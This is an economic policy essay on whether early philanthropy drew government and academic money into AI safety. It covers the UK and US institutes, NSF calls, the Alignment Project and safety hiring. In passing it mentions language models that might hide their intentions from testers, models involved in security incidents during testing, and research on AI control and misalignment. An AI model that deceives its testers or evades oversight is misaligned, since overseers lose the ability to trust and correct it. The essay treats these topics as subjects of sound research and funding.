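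Philanthropists funded more people inside government in Washington than in London. Open Philanthropy placed 15 people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in the first year of a fellowship on AI and biosecurity policy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised a Politico investigation that found more than a dozen fellows whose salaries were funded by philanthropists. Three worked for the senators leading on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Others worked at the defence, state and homeland security departments, or for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

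None of those posts was at NIST or elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and the administration created the institute without waiting for Congress. The fellows may have made officials more worried about long-term risks, but that doesn't show that they influenced the decision. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found that everyone who completed one such fellowship stayed in policy or public service, but that doesn't show influence either. The fellows might have gone into public service without the fellowship, and others with similar views might have taken the same posts if they hadn't.

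RAND, a large research organisation that works mainly for the government, is a closer link. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the executive order. Christiano became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024, so he could influence its tests but not its creation.

### The argument for crowding in

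For early philanthropy to have attracted useful public money, four things need to be true:

1. Philanthropists paid for people, methods or ideas that would not otherwise have been available in 2023.
2. Officials used them in creating or building the institutes.
3. Without them, the governments would have spent less on AI safety, or spent it later.
4. The extra public money did more good there than it would have done elsewhere.

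Philanthropists probably made more expertise available. Redwood and ARC Evals had used donors' money to work on problems that universities mostly ignored. The claim is weaker for individual researchers, because many of the best-known recruits had careers that didn't depend on safety grants. Yarin Gal, the UK institute's first research director, ran a machine learning group at Oxford. Geoffrey Irving, later its chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

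The taskforce's own progress reports show that officials in Britain used this expertise. For the United States, the evidence is mostly that people with philanthropic links were close to the decision.

The argument depends on the claim that governments would have spent less without the early spending, and there is little evidence for that. Britain committed £100 million before it announced any of its partnerships with donor-funded groups, so those partnerships can't explain the original budget. They may explain why the money was spent on safety. The taskforce could have spent much more of it on helping British companies adopt AI, and its chair might have chosen to do that after finding nobody able to test dangerous models.

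Hogarth gave some support for this view in TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), saying that "a community of researchers" had been waiting for the chance to do such public service and that many would accept lower pay. By October he called recruitment the taskforce's hardest problem. Both statements suggest that the taskforce needed people who cared about the mission, since it couldn't match company salaries. Donors had helped build that community, although companies and universities had trained many of its members.

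It is also uncertain whether the public money was well spent. By January 2025 the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, but it often kept its results private and didn't disclose whether companies had acted on them.

### Other explanations

The release of ChatGPT explains why governments acted on AI in 2023 better than it explains why they chose to test models for dangerous capabilities. It drew the attention of ministers across government, and Britain announced its taskforce within six months, so ChatGPT could have prompted governments to act without any help from donors. But they could have responded with privacy rules, copyright law or subsidies for domestic industry instead.

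The two explanations can both be true. ChatGPT may have made ministers want expertise that philanthropists had already paid to develop, and having it available may have let governments set up the institutes sooner.

The effect of the 2023 open letters on the creation of the institutes is hard to separate from that of philanthropy, because donors helped pay for the organisations behind the letters. The Future of Life Institute published a letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement in May that Sunak raised with the company heads. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" in June, after the second letter.

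Britain had its taskforce before the May statement appeared, so the statement can't have caused the taskforce's creation. It may have helped turn the taskforce towards extreme risks. But much of the statement's persuasive force came from signatories such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who ran the companies building the technology and whose views didn't depend on grants. If the Center for AI Safety had not existed, someone else might have collected their signatures.

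Companies spent much more on lobbying than the fellowship programmes cost. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million lobbying the American government in 2022, according to Lazzaro, though this covered many subjects besides AI. Companies had a reason to like the institutes, since voluntary testing might help them avoid stricter laws. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the three leading developers all praised the British institute at its launch.

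Still, Sunak seems to have pressed for testing harder than the companies did. British officials later asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and dropped the request when the companies refused. The companies therefore had great influence over what the institute could do. They could also have stopped it from testing models before release, because it had no legal power to demand access.

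Ministers' own interest probably best explains why the British institute exists. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, and had a recent model in the vaccine taskforce. Clifford and Hogarth were successful investors with direct access to ministers and didn't need a foundation to reach them. Hogarth worked without pay. Two more prime ministers have since kept the institute, despite a change of governing party.

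Recent American policy also suggests that events alone can lead governments to review AI models. In May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the administration was reviving government review of models before release, which its officials had once mocked. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Few people would attribute that change to effective altruist donors. If the arrival of powerful models was enough to change the policy of such a sceptical administration, it would probably have led Britain to test models eventually. But a testing centre and company agreements were already in place, which made it easier for the administration to change course, and early philanthropy may have contributed to both.

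### Countries with little safety philanthropy

Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, Singapore in May and South Korea in November. India announced one in January 2025. None of these countries had much AI safety philanthropy at home, so a government can create an institute without a local network of donor-funded researchers.

But these cases can't show what would have happened without philanthropy anywhere. TIME describes the American, Singaporean and Japanese institutes as having followed the British example. Japan and Singapore sent statements of support for the British institute's launch, and Singapore agreed to work with it on testing. The British institute, AISI, reported in spring 2024 that Britain had signed a testing agreement with the United States. If philanthropy helped create the British institute, it may have indirectly helped create the others.

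Singapore is better evidence that a country could have set up an institute independently. Its government released AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. It might well have created a testing institute without the British example, perhaps one that focused more on everyday reliability and less on loss of control.

The comparison between Britain and the United States fits the crowding-in argument less well. The United States had the largest safety funder, most of the organisations it supported and a programme of paid fellows in government, yet its institute started with about a tenth of the British institute's budget. Political differences could explain the gap, but more philanthropy didn't guarantee a larger institute.

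### Existence, timing, size and focus

A philanthropist could have influenced an institute in several ways, and each implies a different amount of extra public spending. The British institute now receives £66 million a year, or £330 million over five years. With some invented assumptions about what early philanthropy changed, the sums look like this:

| Effect | Invented assumption | Extra public spending over five years |
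|---|---|---|
| Existence | A 5 per cent chance that Britain would otherwise have had no institute | £16.5 million on average |
| Timing | The institute opened a year earlier | £66 million |
| Size | A tenth of its budget is due to philanthropy | £33 million |
| Focus | A quarter of its budget moved to research on loss of control | None |

Donors could have had a large effect by speeding up an institute that would have been created without them. In this example, starting an institute a year earlier adds four times as much spending as a 5 per cent chance of having made it possible, provided the earlier start increases total spending. There is no agreement on which grants to count as the cause, so any precise figure for r would be mostly guesswork.

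Both governments had many other reasons to act, so they would probably have created their institutes without the early spending. It is more plausible that the spending helped Britain create its institute sooner. The taskforce had only months to prepare demonstrations for a summit, and people who already knew how to test models must have saved time. This could have brought the institute forward by a few months or a year. There is little evidence that early spending affected the size of either institute.

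The best-supported effect of early spending is on what the institutes work on. When Irving wrote *Why I joined AISI*, about starting work there in April 2024, most of the institute's technical work was testing for dangerous capabilities and checking companies' safeguards. Irving later moved mainly to research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system won't cause serious harm, and has since left to lead Resolution. The institute now also studies alignment and AI control, the field that Redwood developed. It would probably do less of this work if donors had not supported such research earlier.

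However, ministers also changed the institute's focus, moving it away from bias in 2025. Nothing in the public record links that decision to safety donors. If all the institute's work counts as AI safety, a change of focus has an r of zero, but it could still be very valuable if the new work is more useful than the old.

### The institutes in late 2026

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. It has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion and gives grants through programmes such as the Alignment Project. Its task is to tell governments about the risks of advanced AI and to work on solutions. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there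 is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The role of the UK's AI Security Institute may grow. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister said the institute would help shape international technical standards (Narayan, 2026). But it also depends on good relations with the companies it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

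The American centre works with companies on voluntary standards and tests models for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Britain announced a package of about £600 million for AI in October 2026. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, described it as money for AI security, but the security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) add up to £415 million:

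| Security item | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million |
| Monitoring for disease and developing treatments and vaccines | £65 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems | £70 million |

Much of the rest supports British AI firms and chip design. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million by Budget day on 28 October. Only the £120 million for the institute, a little under two years of its current funding, clearly counts as AI safety as early donors understood it. The biosecurity lab will mainly use AI to detect disease threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

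Only £100 million of the lab's headline figure of up to £300 million is cash, and it comes from the government. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its models, and Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. If the lab would otherwise have paid £20 million for model use, the credits save it £20 million. The remaining £180 million is worth only what the extra use and help add to the lab's research, and providing them may cost the companies much less than the stated price.

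Philanthropy doesn't explain the timing of this package well. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Those incidents could have increased public spending even if donors had given nothing that year. Large philanthropic budgets also didn't stop ministers from spending more.

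### Whether state testing replaces private testing

Public testing could reduce private effort. A company that gets a free government test might spend less on its own, and a donor might stop supporting independent testers once a state institute does similar work. Jade Leung told Perrigo in 2024 that the British institute was probably the best single place for a company to have its models evaluated. A company with only a few weeks for outside testing before a release might choose the institute over a nonprofit.

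Donor-funded testing has continued, however. METR (2026) reported on a project assessing what AI agents could do inside AI companies. METR argues that regularly assessing a whole company is more promising for finding misalignment than testing a single model at its public release, so its work partly covers what the usual pre-release tests miss. This is weak evidence that the state institutes haven't displaced donor funding, because METR might have received even more money without them. Donors could help settle the question by recording when they turn down a testing group because a government already does the same work.

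There are also good reasons to pay for both. Irving told TIME that evaluations can find dangers but can't rule them all out, so a second team using different methods may catch something the first missed. The British institute has released testing software that companies and other governments use, which makes private testing cheaper. And a donor-funded group can keep working if a new government changes an institute's priorities.

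Private money can also displace public money. The taskforce's early partners could have let ministers put off hiring their own experts, but the government quickly built a large team. The risk is more direct when donors pay the salaries of fellows in government. A 1970 American law lets nonprofits do this for people working in federal agencies. If an agency would have hired the same person itself, the donor's money only frees part of the agency's budget for something else.

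The new biosecurity lab may bring a similar problem. In the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government says it wants philanthropists to help fund the lab. A £20 million gift from a foundation could increase the lab's budget by that amount, or it could let the Treasury contribute £20 million less in a later Budget. A foundation could reduce that risk by asking the Treasury to commit its future contributions before the foundation gives.

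## Whether funding calls draw academics into safety research

A government institute can hire researchers and tell them what to work on, but university researchers mostly choose their own subjects. A funder who wants more of them to study AI safety therefore usually issues a funding call, which invites them to compete for money set aside for that topic. The call crowds in academic effort only if some researchers do safety work they would not otherwise have done.

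### Relabelling

Researchers can qualify for safety funding by relabelling, which means describing existing work as safety research without changing it. The grant then supports work they would have done anyway. For example, a professor who has spent ten years checking the software in self-driving cars might add a paragraph about advanced AI to the next proposal and carry on as before.

A real change of direction means working on different questions, such as whether a language model can hide its intentions from the people testing it. Many changes are only partial, such as when a researcher applies a familiar method to a new problem. Proposals are poor evidence of how much a researcher is changing direction, because applicants know what the funder wants to read.

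Relabelled work can still be useful. Methods for checking cars might help with advanced AI, and the grant might let the professor hire another student. But if a general computer science programme would have paid for the same work, the grant raises recorded spending on safety without changing the research. A funder who looks only at spending will then overestimate r.

### What it costs to move a scientist

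In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. Staff there told Myers that they used funding calls on particular topics largely to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants.

Myers scored how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers:

similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in the call × weight in the papers)

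A topic gets more weight the more often it appears in a document and the less common it is elsewhere. Two documents therefore get a high score if they both repeatedly mention the same rare virus, but not if they both just mention cells.

Scientists were much more likely to apply when a call was close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile. The size of the budget mattered far less. An abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year.

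One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be closely related work, and testing a vaccine against a virus related to HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. Going from checking car software to studying deceptive language models looks like a much bigger change.

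The dollar figure probably doesn't apply to AI. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory can cost more than $100,000, whereas many AI experiments need only computing time and access to a model. But AI researchers, like biomedical researchers, have skills and reputations tied to their existing subjects, so safety calls probably attract mostly people who already work on related topics.

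Targeted grants cost more, but Myers found that they may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) found that the terms of a grant affect who applies more than what the winners do. They asked American professors how they would respond to a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Changing the terms by 15 to 30 per cent altered the chance of choosing a given research strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Professors offered smaller grants were more likely to say they would try projects less related to their current work, while those offered larger ones tended to say they would expand what they were already doing. The professors could spend the money on any research, so the result may not hold for a call restricted to safety. Still, it gives funders little reason to think that bigger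 grants alone will bring in newcomers.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

After a year of negotiation, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a safety programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in February 2023. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered American universities and nonprofits $10 million a year for two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. A learning-enabled system, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car, is any system with parts that learn from data.

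The NSF tried to avoid funding existing research relabelled as safety work. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making systems more accurate, and it required applicants to define safety precisely and test whether their methods achieved it. But it also welcomed work on medicine, finance and autonomous machines. An engineer who already studied robot safety could meet all these conditions without changing research topic.

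In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. At least six concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems. A University of Virginia team, for example, planned to test self-driving software against rare but realistic situations. Only two projects were mainly about generative AI: a Harvard project on mathematical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT, and a project at two universities in California and Illinois on checking what such systems generate.

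The mix of subjects suggests that much of the money went to established engineering fields, as Myers's findings would predict. But a project's subject doesn't prove whether it was relabelled. A project on power grids could be new to its team, and the Harvard team could have planned its project before the call.

Open Philanthropy records a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme. Neither that record nor the call shows how the partners divided the $20 million. The call lists Good Ventures separately, but most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, so the $5 million probably covered both their contributions. The NSF would then have paid $15 million, or $3 for every philanthropic dollar.

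That is leverage, not r. If the NSF would otherwise have spent x million dollars on the same kind of work, then:

r = (15 − x) ÷ 5

| What the NSF would have spent on such work anyway | r |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| $10 million | 1 |
| $15 million | 0 |
| $20 million | −1 |

In the bottom row, the NSF would have paid for everything itself, and the foundation merely saved it $5 million.

Three of the NSF's computing divisions ran the programme, so the NSF's share probably came from money for other computing research. Some of that money would have gone to robotics and software verification anyway, which makes an r of 3 unlikely. An r of −1 is also unlikely, because the person who announced the call to safety researchers online described Open Philanthropy's support as essential, and the NSF had no obvious plan to run such a programme on its own. An r anywhere from 0 to 2 seems plausible.

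The NSF did not continue the programme without the outside money. The programme had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call, though some of the grants could run for four years. The partners had planned only two rounds, so the ending doesn't mean they considered it a failure. But a third round paid for entirely by the NSF would have been good evidence that the philanthropists had changed the agency's priorities.

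The NSF returned to the subject in June 2026, when it announced AI Forge with DARPA, the American military's research agency. According to NSF's *AI Forge*, the programme covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks). The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is helping. DARPA (2026) says the idea came from the White House's AI Action Plan and that its purpose is national security, so there is little reason to credit the 2023 grant for the programme. Philanthropists may have had more influence on the choice of topics, since they paid for much of the early work on AI control.

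AI Forge's awards range from $750,000 to $3 million and last up to a year (Almeida 2026, *AI Forge*). A professor new to safety could spend much of that year hiring students and learning the subject, so the terms favour people who already do this work. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. A university can join without committing to any research, so its participation is at most a sign of interest.

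### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Canada's AI safety institute, two British research agencies, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences among the project's first partners. The fund was large for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, a much narrower category than its $168 million total for AI safety that year.

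More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In November 2025 Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, said that about 100 of them were very promising and appealed for another £13 million to £17 million to fund them. By February 2026 total funding had grown by £12 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of the increase to OpenAI. The other new partners included Microsoft, the Australian government and several philanthropic funds.

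This is better evidence of crowding in than most funders can offer, because an official named a gap in public and other funders then nearly filled it. But some of those funders may have been negotiating before the appeal, and OpenAI might otherwise have given its £5.6 million to other outside safety researchers. The announcements also give no figure for the British government's own share, so an outsider can't calculate r. Even the total may be misleading, because some grants appear in two programmes. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, describes two of its researchers' awards as part of both the Alignment Project and a Canadian programme.

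The £27 million eventually paid for 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Irving's appeal had implied a total of £28 million to £32 million for about 100 projects, or roughly £300,000 each. Budgets may have grown as applicants developed their plans, or reviewers may have preferred the more expensive projects. Either way, the gap was a rough estimate.

### What 800 applications show

The number of applications shows that many researchers were willing to do alignment work if someone paid them. There were about 100 strong proposals but 60 grants, which suggests that a shortage of money held back some good projects. The number of applications doesn't show how many applicants were new to the field.

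UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allowed people to submit several proposals, so there may have been far fewer than 800 applicants. The institute also encouraged people it had rejected from two earlier grant programmes to try again. Applying took little effort, since the main sections of the first form were limited to 1,200 words in total.

Applicants also had poor odds, with about 7.5 per cent of applications succeeding. The average grant was £450,000, so the expected funding per application was about £34,000. Myers's fourfold figure also refers to expected funding, and £34,000 is a weak reason for an established professor to change fields, though it justifies spending an afternoon describing work already under way.

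UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invited people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. But UK AISI also judged teams on their experience and track record, and it warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of relevant work. Grants could not pay for training. These rules are sensible for a funder that wants results within two years, but they favour people who need the least persuading to work on safety.

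Some of the winners came from other fields. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They are applying familiar methods to what looks like a new problem for them, so this is probably a real but partial change of direction.

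A project led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford is harder to classify. It will test whether a method for training AI models, which Silverstein had already helped develop, can steer them towards safer behaviour. It will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. Silverstein might have run that second test without a safety grant. A third project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, so it brought nobody new into the field. The institute picked these three projects to show the variety of its grants, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 60 went to newcomers.

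Newcomers may also leave if the money stops. In February 2026 the government promised a second funding round for that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had taken on students for a new line of research would then have reason to return to their earlier work.

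### Other ways to reach outsiders

Some funders look for academics in fields far from AI safety. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme aims to use AI to build mathematical models of critical systems and prove that they are safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many teams from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics.

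Project titles such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" may raise suspicions of relabelling, because a mathematician could have been working on the same theorems anyway. ARIA partly guards against this by expecting its theory teams to contribute to one shared set of mathematical languages for describing systems and their safety requirements. A team that carried on with its old work instead would be fairly easy to spot.

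Open Philanthropy took a broader approach in 2025, when it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical safety research. It invited people who had "barely thought about" these topics and initially asked for only 300 words. It described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand, and told people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. This was a good way to find unexpected candidates, but the number of applications would overstate how many people were ready to switch to safety research.

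The same call offered money to set up laboratories for new professors and for people still looking for academic jobs. This may be a cheaper way to change what universities study than persuading established professors to switch subjects. New professors have to choose a subject and buy equipment anyway, so they have less to give up. Such grants may not increase the total number of safety researchers, since a new safety professor might otherwise have joined an AI company's safety team.

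### Checking what grantees publish

Funders sometimes just ask applicants whether they need the money. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a separate Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has an incentive to say this is true of their research.

Comparing grantees' papers before and after their awards would give better evidence, but none of these funders appears to have published such a comparison. The Alignment Project already has some of the data, because its application form asked for up to five earlier research outputs relevant to the proposal. Those lists would help show which applicants already worked on alignment and which were probably new to it, such as someone who listed only papers on auction theory.

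Comparing grantees' papers before and after their grants would be misleading, because much of computer science has turned to language models since ChatGPT appeared and many grantees would have moved in that direction anyway. The Alignment Project's shortlist allows a better test, since about 40 of the 101 proposals that reached the final stage were not funded. The institute could use a similarity score like Myers's to check whether the winners' later papers moved closer to alignment than those of the unsuccessful finalists.

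Researchers who ran a similar test on a different set of targeted calls found that applicants' work moved towards the topic of the call more than the work of similar scientists who didn't apply, but applicants who won funding moved no faster than those who didn't. Writing a proposal may have been enough to interest people in the topic. If so, a call could draw academics into safety research even if it funded few of them. Alternatively, the calls may have attracted people who were already moving towards the topic, in which case a safety call would mostly pay for a change that was already happening.

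## Whether new safety jobs add researchers or move them around

A funder can pay for full-time safety jobs instead of trying to persuade professors to change subject. But if all of a new laboratory's recruits already worked on AI safety, it can fill every post without adding anyone to the field. It may also have to outbid their old employers, in which case part of the grant goes to higher salaries rather than extra research.

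### When money raises pay

How much of the money goes on pay depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of available researchers for each 1 per cent rise in pay. Imagine that 100 safety researchers earn $200,000 each, and that total spending on their salaries then grows by 30 per cent, from $20 million to $26 million. If pay is multiplied by p and the elasticity is e, the number of researchers is multiplied by p^e, so:

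p × p^e = 1.3

| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in researchers | Cost of each extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | None | No extra researchers |
| 0.5 | 19% | 9% | About $656,000 |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | About $428,000 |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | About $314,000 |

An extra researcher costs much more than one salary because the original 100 get a rise too.

The funder may not notice the problem. If a foundation provides the extra $6 million and the elasticity is 0.5, pay rises to about $238,000 and the foundation can report 25 hires. But the other employers' $20 million now pays for only 84 researchers instead of 100, so the field has gained only 9. Because the other employers haven't changed their spending, r is 0 when measured in dollars, but it is about −0.64 when measured in researchers.

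In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used wage data from a national survey to show that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most of that spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds little to pay, so some of the extra money raises pay instead of adding research. Estimates that ignore this may overstate the benefits of research funding by 30 to 50 per cent. At the top of that range, a programme credited with $150 million of extra research would have produced only $100 million.

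Companies with no government money also had to pay the higher wages, so the spending crowded out some of their research. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get similar pay rises. Their work had little to do with defence, so a general boom in engineering is less likely to explain the result.

AI companies set the pay of AI engineers in general, and safety funders are too small to affect it much. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a report of packages above $700,000 for top software engineers around 2023. But few people have years of experience in safety research, and a foundation committing over $1 billion a year could easily bid up their salaries. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries "to compete for top talent". That could bring in people who would otherwise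 work on making AI more capable. But if two of its grantees are competing for the same person, the foundation is bidding against itself.

*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* argues that universities and mission-driven laboratories should stay out of a pay race with industry. This advice is easier to follow when hiring beginners, many of whom would work for less. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, says it cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni. In a later survey by MATS (2024), 30 per cent of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. MATS (2026) reported that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. Higher stipends would mostly go to people who would have come anyway. Funding more places could bring in more people without raising pay, provided the programme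 could find enough mentors.

### Where a recruit comes from

What a new job adds at first depends on what the recruit was doing before:

| Previous work | Immediate gain for AI safety | Effect of leaving the old job |
|---|---|---|
| Another safety job | Only the difference in usefulness between the two jobs | A safety employer needs a replacement |
| Unrelated academic work | One researcher, who may need time to learn the subject | Other research loses someone, but safety doesn't |
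| Making AI more capable | One researcher | Capabilities work may slow slightly until the company finds a replacement |
| Study or a first job | One beginner, unless they would have found another way in | No safety job becomes vacant |

When someone leaves one safety job for another, the old employer may hire from a third safety group, which then has its own vacancy to fill. This chain of vacancies ends when somebody hires an outsider or leaves a job empty. Let s be the chance that an employer fills a vacancy from another safety job, and q the chance that it hires an outsider who would not otherwise have entered the field. If those chances are the same at every step, the expected number of people a new job adds is:

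q + sq + s²q + … = q ÷ (1 − s)

If 60 per cent of vacancies go to people from other safety jobs, 30 per cent go to outsiders and 10 per cent stay empty, a new job adds 0.75 of a researcher to the field on average. If 60 per cent still go to people from other safety jobs but only 10 per cent go to outsiders and 30 per cent stay empty, it adds 0.25. Employers poach equally often in both cases, so a funder can't tell from a list of a laboratory's recruits and their previous jobs how many researchers the laboratory has added to the field. The funder would also have to ask the employers who lost staff whether they replaced them.

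The real chances surely change along the chain, because senior jobs are harder to fill than junior ones. The outsider hired at the end is also likely to be a beginner. The field's headcount might therefore rise by one while a small group loses the only researcher able to supervise its junior staff.

Moving someone between safety jobs can still do good. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or nonprofits. He argued that the companies already have so many safety staff that each one adds less, and that colleagues would partly cover for anyone who left. If the company hires a replacement from outside the field, the move also adds a researcher. Irving was recruiting for a nonprofit at the time, so he had an interest in the argument. The argument is weaker for research that needs full access to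 a company's newest models.

### Resolution

Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, is the clearest recent example of a large grant paying for hiring in a small labour market. Researchers from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded it in June 2026. Clark described its launch in *Import AI 461* under its original name, Sequent. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments to find stronger reasons to trust a superintelligent system than experiments on today's models can give. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

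Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving followed in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution says only six weeks passed between its first conversation with the foundation and confirmation of the grant. Funders can now commit money far faster than anyone can train an experienced researcher.

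Resolution's seven named founders all came from AISI or Timaeus, so the field had gained nobody when Resolution opened. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to join Timaeus, so Timaeus's earlier funders deserve more of the credit for bringing him into the field.

The departures from AISI are not evidence that the grant lured people away. Irving announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI*, before the grant, and gave family reasons. He later told 80,000 Hours that the move was better for his partner, and that London and the Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work. He might well have taken another safety job in California if Resolution had not existed.

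The departures left AISI with vacancies to fill. Irving stayed on as an adviser and invited experienced researchers to apply for his old job. He also said AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones, so it may have to wait for a replacement or promote someone with less experience. Vacancies are less of a problem for Timaeus, because it merged with Resolution and many of its jobs moved with its staff.

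Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other new organisations. It pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it doesn't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. It doesn't plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring, and admits that this could reduce their opportunities. If its senior recruits were mentoring beginners elsewhere, the organisations they left could lose that mentoring as well as their research time.

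Resolution's main defence is that the same researchers will achieve more together. Colleagues in one building can exchange ideas every day, while separate organisations might do so every six months. For example, one team could design a way for AI systems to check each other's work while another tests whether training would make the systems behave as the design requires. This is a good reason to put the two teams together, but the claim will be hard to test until Resolution has produced more research. The founders also hope to share tools with other groups and will give some of the base grant to outside researchers.

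Making the $52 million partly conditional on hiring protects Coefficient Giving from paying for jobs that Resolution can't fill. But unless the terms also cover where recruits come from, Resolution could meet the condition by hiring staff away from the foundation's other grantees. The foundation is in an unusually good position to check whether this happens, because it also funds the groups that would lose staff.

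### How many safety researchers there are

In September 2025 the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations known for AI safety. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, forecasting, advocacy and similar subjects. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate would reach roughly 750 by September 2026. Resolution's planned staff would equal 5 to 11 per cent of that number, though some will work in operations or security.

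The count is rough because it relies on guesses based on organisations' websites. It includes only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, for instance, and misses many academics whose groups don't call themselves safety groups. Publication figures suggest that the number of missing academics is large. In a 2026 tally of 954 safety papers, only 150 had a recognised safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. Most of the growth in publications has therefore come from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

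Funding has grown much faster than this workforce. Coefficient Giving's commitments have roughly tripled in a year, while the number of technical staff has probably risen by about a fifth. The rest of the money didn't necessarily go into higher pay, because grants also cover computing power and future salaries. These figures also can't be used to calculate the supply elasticity, because alarming news about AI may have drawn in people who would have come at the old salaries.

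### What training programmes add

Training should make more researchers available at any given level of pay. Weronika Żurek, whose review appears in Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026. That is about twice the number of people who worked at safety organisations in 2025.

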